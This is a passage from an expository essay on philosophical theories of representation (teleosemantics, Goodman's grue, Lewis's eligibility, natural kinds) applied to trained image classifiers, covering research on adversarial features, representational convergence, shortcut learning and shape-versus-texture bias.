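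Rupert also offers the theory as a solution to the qua problem. TIGER does not mean "mammal", because most mammals cause other symbols and therefore have a low success rate for TIGER. This works for someone who has seen plenty of other mammals. But the cow classifier has never seen a horse or a sheep, so cows and hoofed mammals have the same success rate for its output. Rupert considers a similar tie for MAMMAL harmless. Tigers may do as well as mammals in general, but combining tigers with mammals just gives the mammals. By the same reasoning, the classifier's tie between cows and hoofed mammals makes its output stand for hoofed mammals.

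### The frog, the fly and the peach

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, **teleological theories** of content, also called teleosemantics, hold that what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. The idea of function comes from biology, where a heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts were selected for pumping blood. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander have developed the best-known versions. These theories can explain error as a kind of malfunction, because a mechanism can have a function that it fails to perform.

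The standard example is a frog that snaps at flies. When a small dark thing moves past, certain nerve cells respond and the frog's tongue shoots out. The cells respond the same way to a lead pellet. If frogs have these cells because the cells helped their ancestors catch flies, the signal means "fly", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

Fodor objected that natural selection does not separate properties that went together in the past. Almost every small dark moving thing near the ancestral frogs was a fly, so a mechanism for catching flies and a mechanism for catching small dark moving things would have given frogs the same meals and the same number of offspring. We can describe the frog's cells either way, and on the second description snapping at the pellet is not a mistake.

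Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* illustrates the point with a creature called Democritus. A mechanism in his brain switches on whenever an orange, round thing is near, and he then eats the thing. Most such things are peaches, which are good for him. To put numbers on this, suppose that out of every 100 objects his ancestors met, 40 were orange and round, including all 36 of the peaches. Eating a peach added 5 units of fitness, and eating one of the other four things subtracted 1. If the mechanism is a peach detector, it had 36 hits that added 180 units and four false alarms that subtracted 4, for a total of 176. If it is a detector of orange, round things, it had 40 hits and no false alarms, and the total is still 176. The two descriptions classify four of the meals differently but give the same total fitness.

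The four bad meals could still have affected evolution. A mutant that ate only the peaches would have gained 180 units and might have replaced Democritus's ancestors. But that would explain why a different mechanism had evolved, not what the existing one is for.

Millikan responds to problems of this sort by looking at the *consumer* of the signal, the system that uses it. The frog's digestive system benefits only if the tongue catches food, so smallness and darkness do not explain why the mechanism survived. Millikan and Neander replied similarly about rabbits that freeze when they see a dog or anything that looks like one. Only real dogs eat rabbits, so the dogs explain the benefit of freezing. Nicholas Agar answered that the best explanation would then mention predators rather than dogs in particular.

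Martínez argues that if benefits determine what a signal means, there is no natural place to stop adding conditions. Democritus gains from a peach only if it is nutritious, free of poison and not next to a predator, so the signal ends up meaning just "something good for Democritus". Neander instead defines the meaning by what the mechanism responds to, which gives "orange, round thing". Martínez sees the opposite danger in this approach, since the mechanism also responds to a pattern on the retina and to the activity of the nerve cells just before it in the chain.

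Martínez himself proposes building the content out of the candidates instead of choosing among them. Peaches are orange, round, sweet and nourishing, and these properties occur together because of the way peaches grow. Philosophers call such a group a *homeostatic property cluster*. Martínez derives a single cluster from the properties that the mechanism relied on while it was spreading through the population, and takes that cluster as the content. For cows, the cluster would presumably include hooves, horns and an udder. It is less clear whether the cluster would exclude grass, because farmers keep cows in fields, and this is a stable reason for cows and grass to occur together.

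### Gradient descent as a selection process

The cow classifier's training resembles natural selection in some ways. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights as the variation and gradient descent as the selective force, which strengthens patterns that reduce error and weakens the rest. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts stochastic gradient descent as a form of cumulative selection, with each step using a random sample of the training data. One objection is that mutations are random, whereas the gradient directs each change towards a lower loss. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* replies that counting such biased searches as cumulative selection does little harm.

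The similarity that matters for teleosemantics is that past success explains why a mechanism exists. If a unit in the network has strong connections because it helped lower the loss, it has something like a function.

Developers can also rerun the learning process under different conditions, which biologists cannot do with frogs. They could start from the same random weights and train a second network on the same photographs with the cows painted out and the labels unchanged. If the green-texture unit develops anyway, its development did not depend on the cows. They could then restore the cows, paint out the grass and see whether the unit fails to appear. A theory like Neander's, based on what the mechanism responds to, would have unusually good evidence to draw on, and that evidence would favour grass.

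A theory based on benefits has more trouble. A fly nourishes a frog because of what the fly is made of, but a correct answer about a cow photograph lowers the loss because of the label attached to it. An answer succeeded in training only because it matched the label, and Ben's labels were the same as Ann's. To extend this to new photographs, we would have to ask what label somebody *would* have given them, which brings back the labeller's intention.

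Learning from rewards can be different. In CoinRun, the coin benefits the agent roughly as the fly benefits the frog, since touching it earns the reward. A theorist who appeals to benefits can therefore say that whatever guides the agent has the function of leading it to coins, and that running past one is a failure, even though the coin and the end of the level coincided throughout training. This is the best case for teleosemantics among the trained systems considered so far, but it still faces Martínez's worry about where to stop, since "whatever brings a reward" explains the agent's success at least as well as "coin" does.

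Selection also happens more slowly outside the network, as companies keep some classifiers and drop others. If dairy farmers pay only for networks that can find cows in barns, the networks that stay in use do so because they find cows. This could favor "cow" over "thing on grass", but only once some cows have turned up off grass and affected which networks were kept.

The start of training poses a further difficulty. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains what a state represents within a system already organised to use it, but not how that organisation first arises. At the first training step, the classifier's weights are random, and no later layer is set up to use the green unit as a sign of anything. A teleological account of the trained network would therefore also have to explain when such use begins.

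### The debate about trained networks

Philosophers have recently applied these theories to much larger systems. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As models become larger and better, their representations increasingly match in which inputs they treat as similar, even if the models have different designs or handle different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality.

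Landau and Keren answer that such agreement cannot solve the disjunction problem. It shows that two models organise their inputs in similar ways, but not what any of their internal states represents. Two classifiers that both relied on the grass might agree almost perfectly. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. Correcting for this removed much of the reported agreement, although some agreement about local structure remained.

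Landau and Keren look more favourably on teleosemantics, especially Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning as well as evolution can provide functions. They test it on Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that a lightning strike produces by accident. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on the classical theories his thoughts are about nothing. Shea accepts that this is true when Swampman is created, but holds that his states can acquire content once he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. The equivalent for a network would be one whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match Ann's trained weights. If its owners never trained it further and it received no feedback, it would classify every picture exactly as Ann's network does, but it is hard to see how it would ever acquire content on Shea's account.

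Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who study a network's internal parts to learn how it works, need some answer to these questions whenever they label a unit a "cat detector". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, ask what would make an internal state represent cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things. They recommend work by the philosopher Harding, who turned theories of content into experimental tests. The tests combine *probes*, small classifiers that try to read a property off a network's internal activity, with interventions that alter the activity to see whether the network uses that information. Harding argues that one popular method of erasing information from a network cannot separate the content a researcher has in mind from confounding content. An experimenter who tested the cow classifier only on its original photographs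 would have the same problem, because any activity that revealed a cow would also reveal grass.

Language models raise a similar problem about words and things. Researchers have found that a model's internal activity for colour words partly mirrors the similarities between the colours. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns against concluding from this that the model represents colours, because writing about colours may have much the same structure as the colours, and the model may be using only the patterns in the writing. Williams thinks that a correspondence can give an internal state content only if the model exploits the correspondence in a way that explains its success at a task. Given this condition, he takes seriously the possibility that models trained only on text represent things in the world.

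A different approach ignores history and surroundings. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers trained networks with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. From the pattern of connections alone, they could tell with 100 per cent accuracy which class each output unit stood for. They take this as evidence that a network's structure determines what its states represent. But Ann's network and Ben's have identical connections, so a method that found the output for "cow" in hers would find the same unit in his, where it is the output for "on grass".

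## Grue and the appeal to natural kinds

One of the kinds that fitted every photograph in the cow classifier's training set was "cows photographed before 2030 or boats photographed in 2030 or later". Most people would dismiss this kind as made up, and several of the theories described so far depend on being able to dismiss such kinds. Maddy assumed that the world is divided into natural kinds, Rupert counted only natural kinds, and Yablo suggested weighing proportionality against naturalness. Nelson Goodman argued that it is hard to say what is wrong with a made-up kind.

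### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman defined a new colour word, "grue", using a future time *t*. It applies to "all things examined before *t* just in case they are green" and to everything else "just in case they are blue", where "just in case" means "if and only if". "Bleen" swaps the two colours. An emerald examined last year is grue because it is green, and one that nobody examines before *t* is grue only if it is blue, so no stone has to change colour to be grue.

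Let *t* be the start of 2030, and suppose that jewellers have examined a thousand emeralds and found them all green. All thousand are also grue. If each instance of a generalisation supports it, then "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have exactly the same support. Yet they imply different colours for the first emerald dug up in 2030. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, points out that either the argument about green is as bad as the argument about grue, or the two differ in some relevant way.

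Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if its observed instances support the claim that unobserved cases are like them. Nearly everyone agrees that "green" is projectible and "grue" is not, and the **new riddle of induction** is to explain why.

### The symmetry argument

The obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a date. In one of the first replies to Goodman, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed separating primitive properties such as green from complex ones such as grue, as Hatef (2024) recounts in *Projectibility and Science*. Goodman answered that people who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would have to learn "green" and "blue" from definitions that mention a date.

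| When somebody first examines the thing | English word | Word in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | green | grue |
| Before 2030 | blue | bleen |
| In 2030 or later, or never | green | bleen |
| In 2030 or later, or never | blue | grue |

For these speakers, a thing is green if it is grue and somebody examines it before 2030, or if it is bleen and nobody does. The date now appears in the definition of "green" instead of "grue", which is a basic term for them.

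Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, explains why this reply is so hard to answer. If we swap "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" throughout the definition of "grue", we get the definition of "green", word for word, so any purely formal objection to one word applies equally to the other. Speakers who use "grue" can also answer an English speaker who might object that green emeralds from before and after 2030 are the same colour, whereas grue ones are not. They can have their own word for "same", under which grue emeralds match and green ones don't.

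Philosophers had long known that a pattern can continue in more than one way. Norton mentions David Hume, who observed in 1748 that bread might stop nourishing us, and William Stanley Jevons, who in 1874 collected number patterns that hold for a while and then break down. Goodman added an argument that no theory of induction could choose between the continuations.

The same argument applies to rival kinds. Training photographs cannot separate "cow" from a contrived rival that has the same members among them, and developers cannot reject the rival just because its definition is longer or contains more terms. In a language with one word for "cow before 2030 or boat from 2030" and another for "boat before 2030 or cow from 2030", "cow" needs a long definition with a date in it.

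### Words with a track record

Goodman's own solution was **entrenchment**. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often used it, or another predicate with the same extension, to predict unexamined cases from examined ones. People have been predicting the colour of green things for thousands of years, whereas almost nobody has used "grue" to predict anything. When two predictions conflict and one uses a much better entrenched predicate, Goodman tells us to reject the other. Entrenchment depends on actual use, since the old predictions about green things would have been just as true if people had made them about grue things.

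Hatef objects that this makes good reasoning depend on the language people happen to speak. If a community had talked about grue things for centuries, its members would be right to expect blue emeralds in 2030.

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, doubts that anyone could measure entrenchment. It isn't clear whether an experiment that someone can repeat at home a thousand times a day should count for more than one at CERN that took 20 years to prepare. Scorzato also thinks the rule gives wrong answers, because it would favour an old theory with many special corrections over a new one that is simple and accurate. He does accept that past theories influence what people bother to record.

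An image classifier with random starting weights has no history of predictions through which terms could become entrenched. A language model has access to one through its training text, where "green" is common and "grue" appears mostly in philosophy. This might help explain why a language model's word "cow" doesn't cover boats, but it wouldn't help separate "cow" from "mammal" or "grass", which people have also long used in predictions.

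### Quine and the sense of similarity

In his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine proposed that a projectible predicate is true of all and only the things of some kind, and he connected kinds with similarity. We expect the next emerald to be green because two green emeralds seem more alike than a green one and a blue one. According to Quine, people are born with a sense of similarity, and could not learn a language or form any expectations without it.

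In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine suggests that our sense of similarity fits nature well enough for everyday predictions because natural selection produced it. Animals that grouped things badly would have made bad predictions. This sense changes as a person grows up, and in science, standards that depend on theory eventually replace it. Biologists, for example, group whales with cows even though whales look like fish.

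The appeal to evolution is open to an objection like Fodor's about the frog. All the relevant selection took place before 2030, when sorting by greenness and sorting by grueness would have led our ancestors to the same food. One could reply that an eye that sorted by grueness would need something like a clock as well as a sensitivity to light, and that there was no selection pressure for one. This is a good reason to think that our eyes detect green, but biologists reached that conclusion by induction.

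Hatef considers this circularity at length. We want science to identify the projectible predicates, but scientists must already rely on projectible predicates when they generalise. Hilary Kornblith pointed out that one sample of copper is enough to show that all copper conducts electricity, if copper is uniform in that respect. But knowing that it is uniform already requires knowing something about natural kinds. To avoid the circularity, Hatef supports the reality of scientific kinds with philosophical arguments for scientific realism instead of with scientific method. He admits that this fails if those arguments also depend on induction, and it is not obvious that they don't.

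Quine was more cautious about natural kinds than this debate might suggest. Hubálek (2025) quotes him as writing, "Relative similarity is what is objective; not natural kinds."

A classifier's inductive bias, which comes from its design and training method, is the nearest thing it has to an innate sense of similarity. Engineers keep designs that work, so this bias has undergone some selection. But they have usually tested those designs on pictures from the same source as the training data. If "cow" and "thing on grass" coincide throughout that source, such tests cannot favour designs that learn "cow" over designs that learn "thing on grass".

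### When two descriptions are the same description

Norton accepts the symmetry argument but tries to show that it does less damage than Goodman thought. He compares green and grue with cases in physics where two descriptions have exactly the same form. For instance, adding a constant to the gravitational potential everywhere changes its values but none of the motions the theory predicts. Physicists conclude that the old and new values describe the same field.

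Norton's main example is a universe in which all lengths and durations double overnight while all masses halve. The speed of light is a length divided by a time, so it stays the same. Planck's constant has units of mass times length squared divided by time, and ½ × 2² ÷ 2 = 1, so it doesn't change either. Gravity would make the expansion detectable, so Norton asks the reader to imagine a world without gravity. Green light with a frequency of 550 terahertz would then drop to 275 terahertz, which is infrared, but every clock and prism would change in step, so no experiment could detect the difference. Norton thinks the natural conclusion is that only the units have changed.

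Let "green#" mean green before the expansion and infrared after it. Speakers who describe the world as expanding say that all emeralds are green#, while speakers who don't describe it that way say that all emeralds are green. If the two descriptions match in every respect, the speakers agree about the facts, just as two people do when one says an object is 1 inch long and the other says it is 2.54 centimetres long. A theory of induction should not choose between the two descriptions. By hypothesis, neither could express any real difference that someone might insist remains.

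In ordinary life, however, green and grue are not symmetrical. A person who expects the next emerald to be blue disagrees with the jewellers about a fact, and other facts bear on who is right. Norton cites the fact that gems of the same type generally share their physical properties, including colour. No similar regularity holds for grue-like properties. We know this from further inductions in gemology and chemistry, and Norton believes that such local facts, rather than a universal rule, justify inductive inferences.

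This convincingly answers the claim that *no* theory of induction could prefer green. It does not provide such a theory, and Norton says that choosing among the continuations of a pattern is the old problem of induction, which he takes up elsewhere.

Facts also break the symmetry for the cow classifier. The network receives only pixel values, so if a photograph from 2029 and a photograph from 2031 have the same pixels, it gives them the same output. It therefore cannot track "cow before 2030 or boat from 2030" unless the pictures reveal their dates, perhaps through a printed timestamp or a new style of boat. A sceptic could still claim that the output *stands for* the contrived kind, and that the network will start making mistakes about boats in 2030. Norton's argument does not exclude this claim, because the claim is about what the output means and not how the network behaves.

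### Lewis on eligible meanings

David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, argued that the world helps to determine what words and thoughts mean. He accepted a conception of properties on which any class of things, however mixed, corresponds to a property. Such properties, in words quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*, "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well". Lewis added that a small minority of them are *natural*, and that these account for real similarities and for the causal powers of things. Naturalness comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* contrasts being electrically charged with being electrically charged and not part of a fish.

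Lewis applied this to an argument of Putnam's. If an interpretation of someone's language only has to make that person's whole theory of the world true, far too many interpretations pass, because we can assign a word to a peculiar class and compensate by assigning other words to peculiar classes. Putnam thought that a speaker could not stipulate a further test, since the words of the stipulation could be reinterpreted too. Lewis agreed, but replied that the missing constraint comes from the things referred to, since "it takes two to make a reference." Some properties are more *eligible* than others to be meant because they are more natural.

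Grue is eligible to some degree, since philosophers can talk about it. But Lewis holds that if two interpretations fit a speaker equally well, and one assigns grue to a word where the other assigns a colour, the one that assigns the colour is correct. He treats Kripke's puzzle about "quaddition" the same way. Quaddition agrees with addition for small numbers but gives 5 once a number passes some limit. Lewis holds that a pupil who has only added small numbers means addition, because quaddition is "worse by a disjunction".

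Eligibility also gives a way to choose among individuals, which was one of Sterelny's three gaps. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of air and other matter that is always a few steps behind him. The density and chemistry of matter change abruptly where Bruce ends, but not at the edge of the chunk. This makes Bruce a much better candidate for a name than the chunk.

Lewis's view rules out the sceptic's interpretation of the classifier, because "cow" fits the training photographs as well as the contrived kind does and is more natural. The result is less clear for a network that relies on grass. Its answers to new pictures fit "thing on grass" better, but "cow" is probably the more natural kind. Lewis says that we must balance eligibility against fit, but he doesn't say how much weight to give each.

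His view also requires a way to tell which properties are natural. Hatef notes that philosophers who locate entrenchment in the world often treat it as basic and rely on science to find it. Lewis expected physics to discover the perfectly natural properties, such as the "colours" of quarks. "Cow" is very far from such properties, and nobody has a method for measuring whether it is closer to them than "thing on grass" is. Some philosophers would rather do without perfectly natural properties. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* modifies Lewis's theories of several subjects, including reference, so that they no longer depend on such properties.

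In his treatment of thought, Lewis held that we should interpret a person as having the inductive habits we would consider reasonable in someone with that person's experience, such as a bias towards green over grue. This is a sensible assumption about other people, whose eyes and brains resemble ours, but we would need to test it for a network.

### Simplicity and the choice of language

Scientists and engineers often say they prefer the simplest rule that fits the data. Goodman's symmetry is a problem for this principle too, because a rule's simplicity depends on the language it is written in. In Scorzato's extreme example, any theory, however complicated, can be written as "Ξ = 0" if Ξ is defined as a quantity that is zero exactly when all of the theory's assumptions hold. Lewis had already made the same point with a predicate *F* that applies to everything in any world where a given theory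 is true, which reduces the theory to "everything is *F*".

In the earlier example with four yes-or-no features, a learner limited to single-feature rules could not choose between "hoofed" and "on grass", because the two always had the same answer in training. Now suppose we describe the same pictures with a new feature, "match", which is "yes" when those two answers are the same.

- *Replace "on grass" with "match".* During training, "match" is always "yes", so it cannot predict the labels. The only single-feature rule that fits is "hoofed".
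- *Replace "hoofed" with "match".* Now the only one that fits is "on grass".

Neither change loses information. For example, if a thing is hoofed and "match" is "no", it follows that the thing is not on grass. The two learners have the same pictures, labels and preference for short rules, yet they give opposite answers for all eight inputs outside the training set. In the second learner's language, "hoofed" is a grue-like word. It means "on grass" when "match" is "yes" and "not on grass" when "match" is "no", so "match" takes the place of "examined before *t*".

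*Kolmogorov complexity* measures the simplicity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes this length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the data. But that amount depends on the two languages and can be as large as we like, because we can design a language with a one-letter command for any rule we choose. With a limited training set, the choice of language can therefore determine which rule counts as simplest.

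Lewis proposed comparing theories only in a language whose basic words stand for perfectly natural properties. Scorzato looks instead at what people can measure directly. He argues that a single direct measurement always gives one unbroken range of values. A thermometer might show 20 ± 1 degrees, but no single reading is "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1".

Suppose somebody first examines a green stone within moments of the start of 2030, using a slightly inaccurate clock. In English, they can describe the result as a single range, green at about midnight. In the language of grue and bleen, the same result covers two possibilities, because the stone is grue if they examined it just before midnight and bleen if they examined it just after. Likewise, if we find a drawer of green stones in 2040 with no record of when anyone first saw them, we can tell that they are green but not whether they are grue.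 We can find out whether a stone is grue only by combining a colour measurement with information about when it was first examined.

Scorzato then defines the complexity of a theory *M* as

*C*(*M*) = min length[*P*(*M*′)],

where *P*(*M*′) is the list of assumptions of a formulation *M*′, and the minimum covers every formulation that is equivalent to *M* both logically and in what it treats as measurable, with the same precision. "Ξ = 0" usually drops out because nobody can measure Ξ to the required precision.

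He illustrates this with a satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. The theory must also assume that everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. Its supporters could hide this assumption by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, and saying that Ξ-people seldom lie. But they could use that word throughout science without losing accuracy only if every survey on every subject had asked about Bielefeld.

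Scorzato's idea of an unbroken range requires some way to decide which values are adjacent, and a critic might suspect that he relies on English to do this. He answers that adjacency depends on which values a real instrument is likely to confuse. If he is right, his proposal is an example of what Norton described, in which facts about the world break the symmetry.

The proposal does little to help choose between cows and grass. A rule for detecting either kind has to start from the brightness and colour that a camera measures. The rule for grass is likely to be shorter, because a patch of green texture is easier to describe in pixels than an animal that can stand, lie down or face away. If we fix pixels as the language, a preference for simplicity may therefore favour the wrong kind, and trained networks often do show such a preference.

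### Features that people cannot see

Researchers can use trained networks to test whether a learner that fits its data well will arrive at kinds that people recognise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, published in 2019 by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, reports an influential experiment on this question. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to change a network's answer. For example, an altered picture of a cat may look exactly like the original, yet the network calls it a dog. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the network was responding to patterns that really do help to predict the labels, although many researchers had regarded such errors as a malfunction.

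They defined a feature as a function *f* that assigns a number to each picture. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the correct label. It is *robust* if it stays useful when an opponent makes the worst possible small change to every picture. A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*.

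To find out whether non-robust features alone could teach a network anything, they built a peculiar training set:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.
2. For each training photograph they chose a target category, and altered the pixels slightly until the classifier gave that answer.
3. They labelled the altered photograph with the target category. To a person, the result was a picture of a cat labelled "dog".
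4. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

When they chose the target categories at random, the new network got 63.3 per cent of the ordinary test photographs right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for normal training. In a harder version, they gave each category the label of the next one in the list. A network that learned from the visible objects would have got every test photograph wrong, but the new network got 43.7 per cent right.

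So the patterns the first classifier used were present in the original photographs, and what a network learned from them carried over to new photographs. In that limited sense they are projectible, although no human language has words for them. This is a problem for anyone who expects the human sense of similarity Quine described to reveal what a network has learned.

Later work narrowed the result. In a 2019 response, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are just errors. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures. A natural kind should be useful for many purposes, so this finding counts against treating non-robust features as natural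 kinds.

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner distinguishes between features of the world that people cannot perceive and artefacts that arise when the world interacts with a particular instrument. A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact rather than an object in the scene, but someone who understands cameras can use it to work out where the sun was. Buckner suggests that some of the features networks use may be similar, which would make them predictive only while the instrument and the conditions stay much the same.

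In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024), Florian Boge calls the parts of a network that respond to such features *functional concept proxies*. These are internal structures that sometimes give a network the abilities that concepts give people. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Boge is interested in the opposite situation, in which a network succeeds because it has found something real that scientists cannot identify. Calling the structure a proxy leaves its extension open, because we cannot say which new cases it ought to cover without knowing what the network has found.

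### Agreement between networks

If nature guides learners towards certain kinds, different networks should group things in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed roughly this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. To compare two models, they gave both the same inputs and found each input's nearest neighbours in each model's internal activity. The score was the share of neighbours the two models had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks agreed with each other more than the weaker ones did. Language models also agreed more with vision models as they improved, but the score reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that was a lot or a little.

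A stronger test in 2025 supported the hypothesis. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Rishi Jha and colleagues worked with embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text. They trained a program to convert one model's embeddings into another's without showing it the same text in both forms. In the best cases, the similarity between the converted embedding and the real one was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. This would hardly be possible if each model arranged texts in its own arbitrary way. The correction by Gröger and colleagues, which left only some local agreement, counts against the hypothesis.

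The remaining agreement is some evidence against grue-like concepts in these models, because there are endless ways to build a contrived kind and separately trained models would be unlikely to learn the same one. But the models may agree because they share training data and similar designs, rather than because their concepts track natural kinds. They may also agree with each other without agreeing with people. Ilyas and colleagues suggested that one adversarial image often causes errors in several networks because the networks have all learned the same non-robust features.

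### Cows and mammals are both natural

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a kind is natural if it corresponds to a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and not human interests. Muhammad Ali Khalidi emphasises that scientists keep revising their categories until the members share properties that are projectible and help to explain other things. By this standard, we can reject grue and "cow before 2030 or boat from 2030". "Thing on grass" also meets it poorly, because learning that one thing on a lawn has a liver gives us no reason to think that the deckchair next to it has one.

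"Cow" and "mammal" both qualify as natural kinds. If we find three small bones in the middle ear of one cow, we can expect them in every mammal. If we count 60 chromosomes in her cells, we can expect 60 in other cows but not in horses, which have 64. "Hoofed mammal" leaves out whales, which descend from hoofed animals, but biologists can fix this by including them. How far we should generalise depends on the property we have found.

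Degrees of naturalness do not obviously help. If a kind is more natural when its members have more in common, then "Holstein" is more natural than "cow", and a herd of clones is more natural than "Holstein". If a kind is more natural when it figures in wider generalisations, then "mammal" is more natural than any of these. We can't tell from a classifier's label which standard matters, because a 1 attached to a photograph contains no information about the animal's ear bones or chromosomes.

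## Shortcut learning and which rival a network settles on

Both "cow" and "thing on grass" match the labels in the training photographs, so how a classifier labels a cow on a beach depends on its *inductive bias*, which is whatever leads a learner to prefer one rule over others that fit its data equally well. Researchers measure this bias by training networks on pictures in which the cues coincide and then testing them on pictures in which the cues conflict.

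### Shortcuts and intended rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, brought many strange failures of neural networks together under one name. A **shortcut** is a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. To place shortcuts among other rules, they describe four groups, each of which lies inside the one before it:

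- *All possible rules.* Most of these do not solve the task at all.
- *Rules that fit the training examples.* Some of these merely memorise the examples and fail on new ones.
- *Rules that also work on new examples from the same distribution.* Shortcuts get this far.
- *The intended rule.* This one keeps working when the distribution changes.

Their example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger. A network could therefore succeed by using shape, the number of white pixels or position. The network used position, and when they moved the stars and moons to other corners, it did no better than guessing.

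Which rule counts as a shortcut depends on what people want the network to learn. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". A network that relies on grass has taken a shortcut for Ann, who wants it to detect cows. For Ben, who wants it to detect grass, the shortcut is relying on cows, and a network that does so will fail when he shows it an empty meadow.

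Developers usually test a network on photographs set aside at random from their collection. This cannot expose a shortcut, because the cues coincide in those photographs too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospitals, for instance from a metal token on the scans, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. They also report that networks have failed to recognise cows away from grassland, and that one labelled an empty green landscape a "herd of grazing sheep".

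Animals take shortcuts too. Rats in one laboratory found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. They had seemed to be using small differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision.

### Shape against texture

The best-known test of this sort sets an object's shape against its surface texture. In ordinary photographs the two go together, since things shaped like cats have cat fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used an algorithm called style transfer to redraw photographs of objects with the texture of something else, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They asked people and networks to sort 1,280 of these pictures into 16 everyday categories.

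When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The figure was much lower for four networks trained on ImageNet: 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. All four are *convolutional networks*, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture.

The same study had already found that the networks did worse than people on silhouettes and outline drawings. That result was hard to interpret because these images look so unlike photographs that a network might fail on them whatever cue it used. This is less of a problem with style transfer, which keeps more of a photograph's appearance.

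To test whether the architecture forced this preference, the researchers gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81 per cent of the time, so the architecture could learn to use shapes. Shape was mostly unnecessary for classifying the original photographs. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures. The same design reached only 10 per cent when trained and tested on the repainted ones.

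### Preference and reliance

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question what the shape-and-texture test measures. They argue that when two cues conflict, a network can follow the more conspicuous one even if it depends mainly on the other in normal pictures. Style transfer strengthens the texture cue by covering the background as well as the object with the new texture. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

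*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) provides direct evidence for the complaint about backgrounds. It describes a version of the test with the texture masked out everywhere except on the object. Networks scored higher for shape on this version, although the shapes had not changed.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of making two cues compete. They smoothed away the texture, turned the picture grey, or cut it into a grid and shuffled the squares. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the shapes of the parts. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy without texture and 83 per cent after the 3 by 3 shuffle, but only 28 per cent after the 6 by 6 shuffle. People kept 76 per cent after the 6 by 6 shuffle. The researchers conclude that such networks rely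 mostly on local shape, such as the contour of an ear or a wheel.

Shuffled pictures are also unlike anything in the training data, so some of that drop may come from unfamiliarity, as with the outline drawings. Still, the experiment shows that the network uses much more than texture. Networks with newer training methods or designs lost less accuracy on the fine shuffle. An up-to-date version of ResNet-50 kept 62 per cent of its accuracy, and a newer network called ConvNeXtV2 kept 65 per cent.

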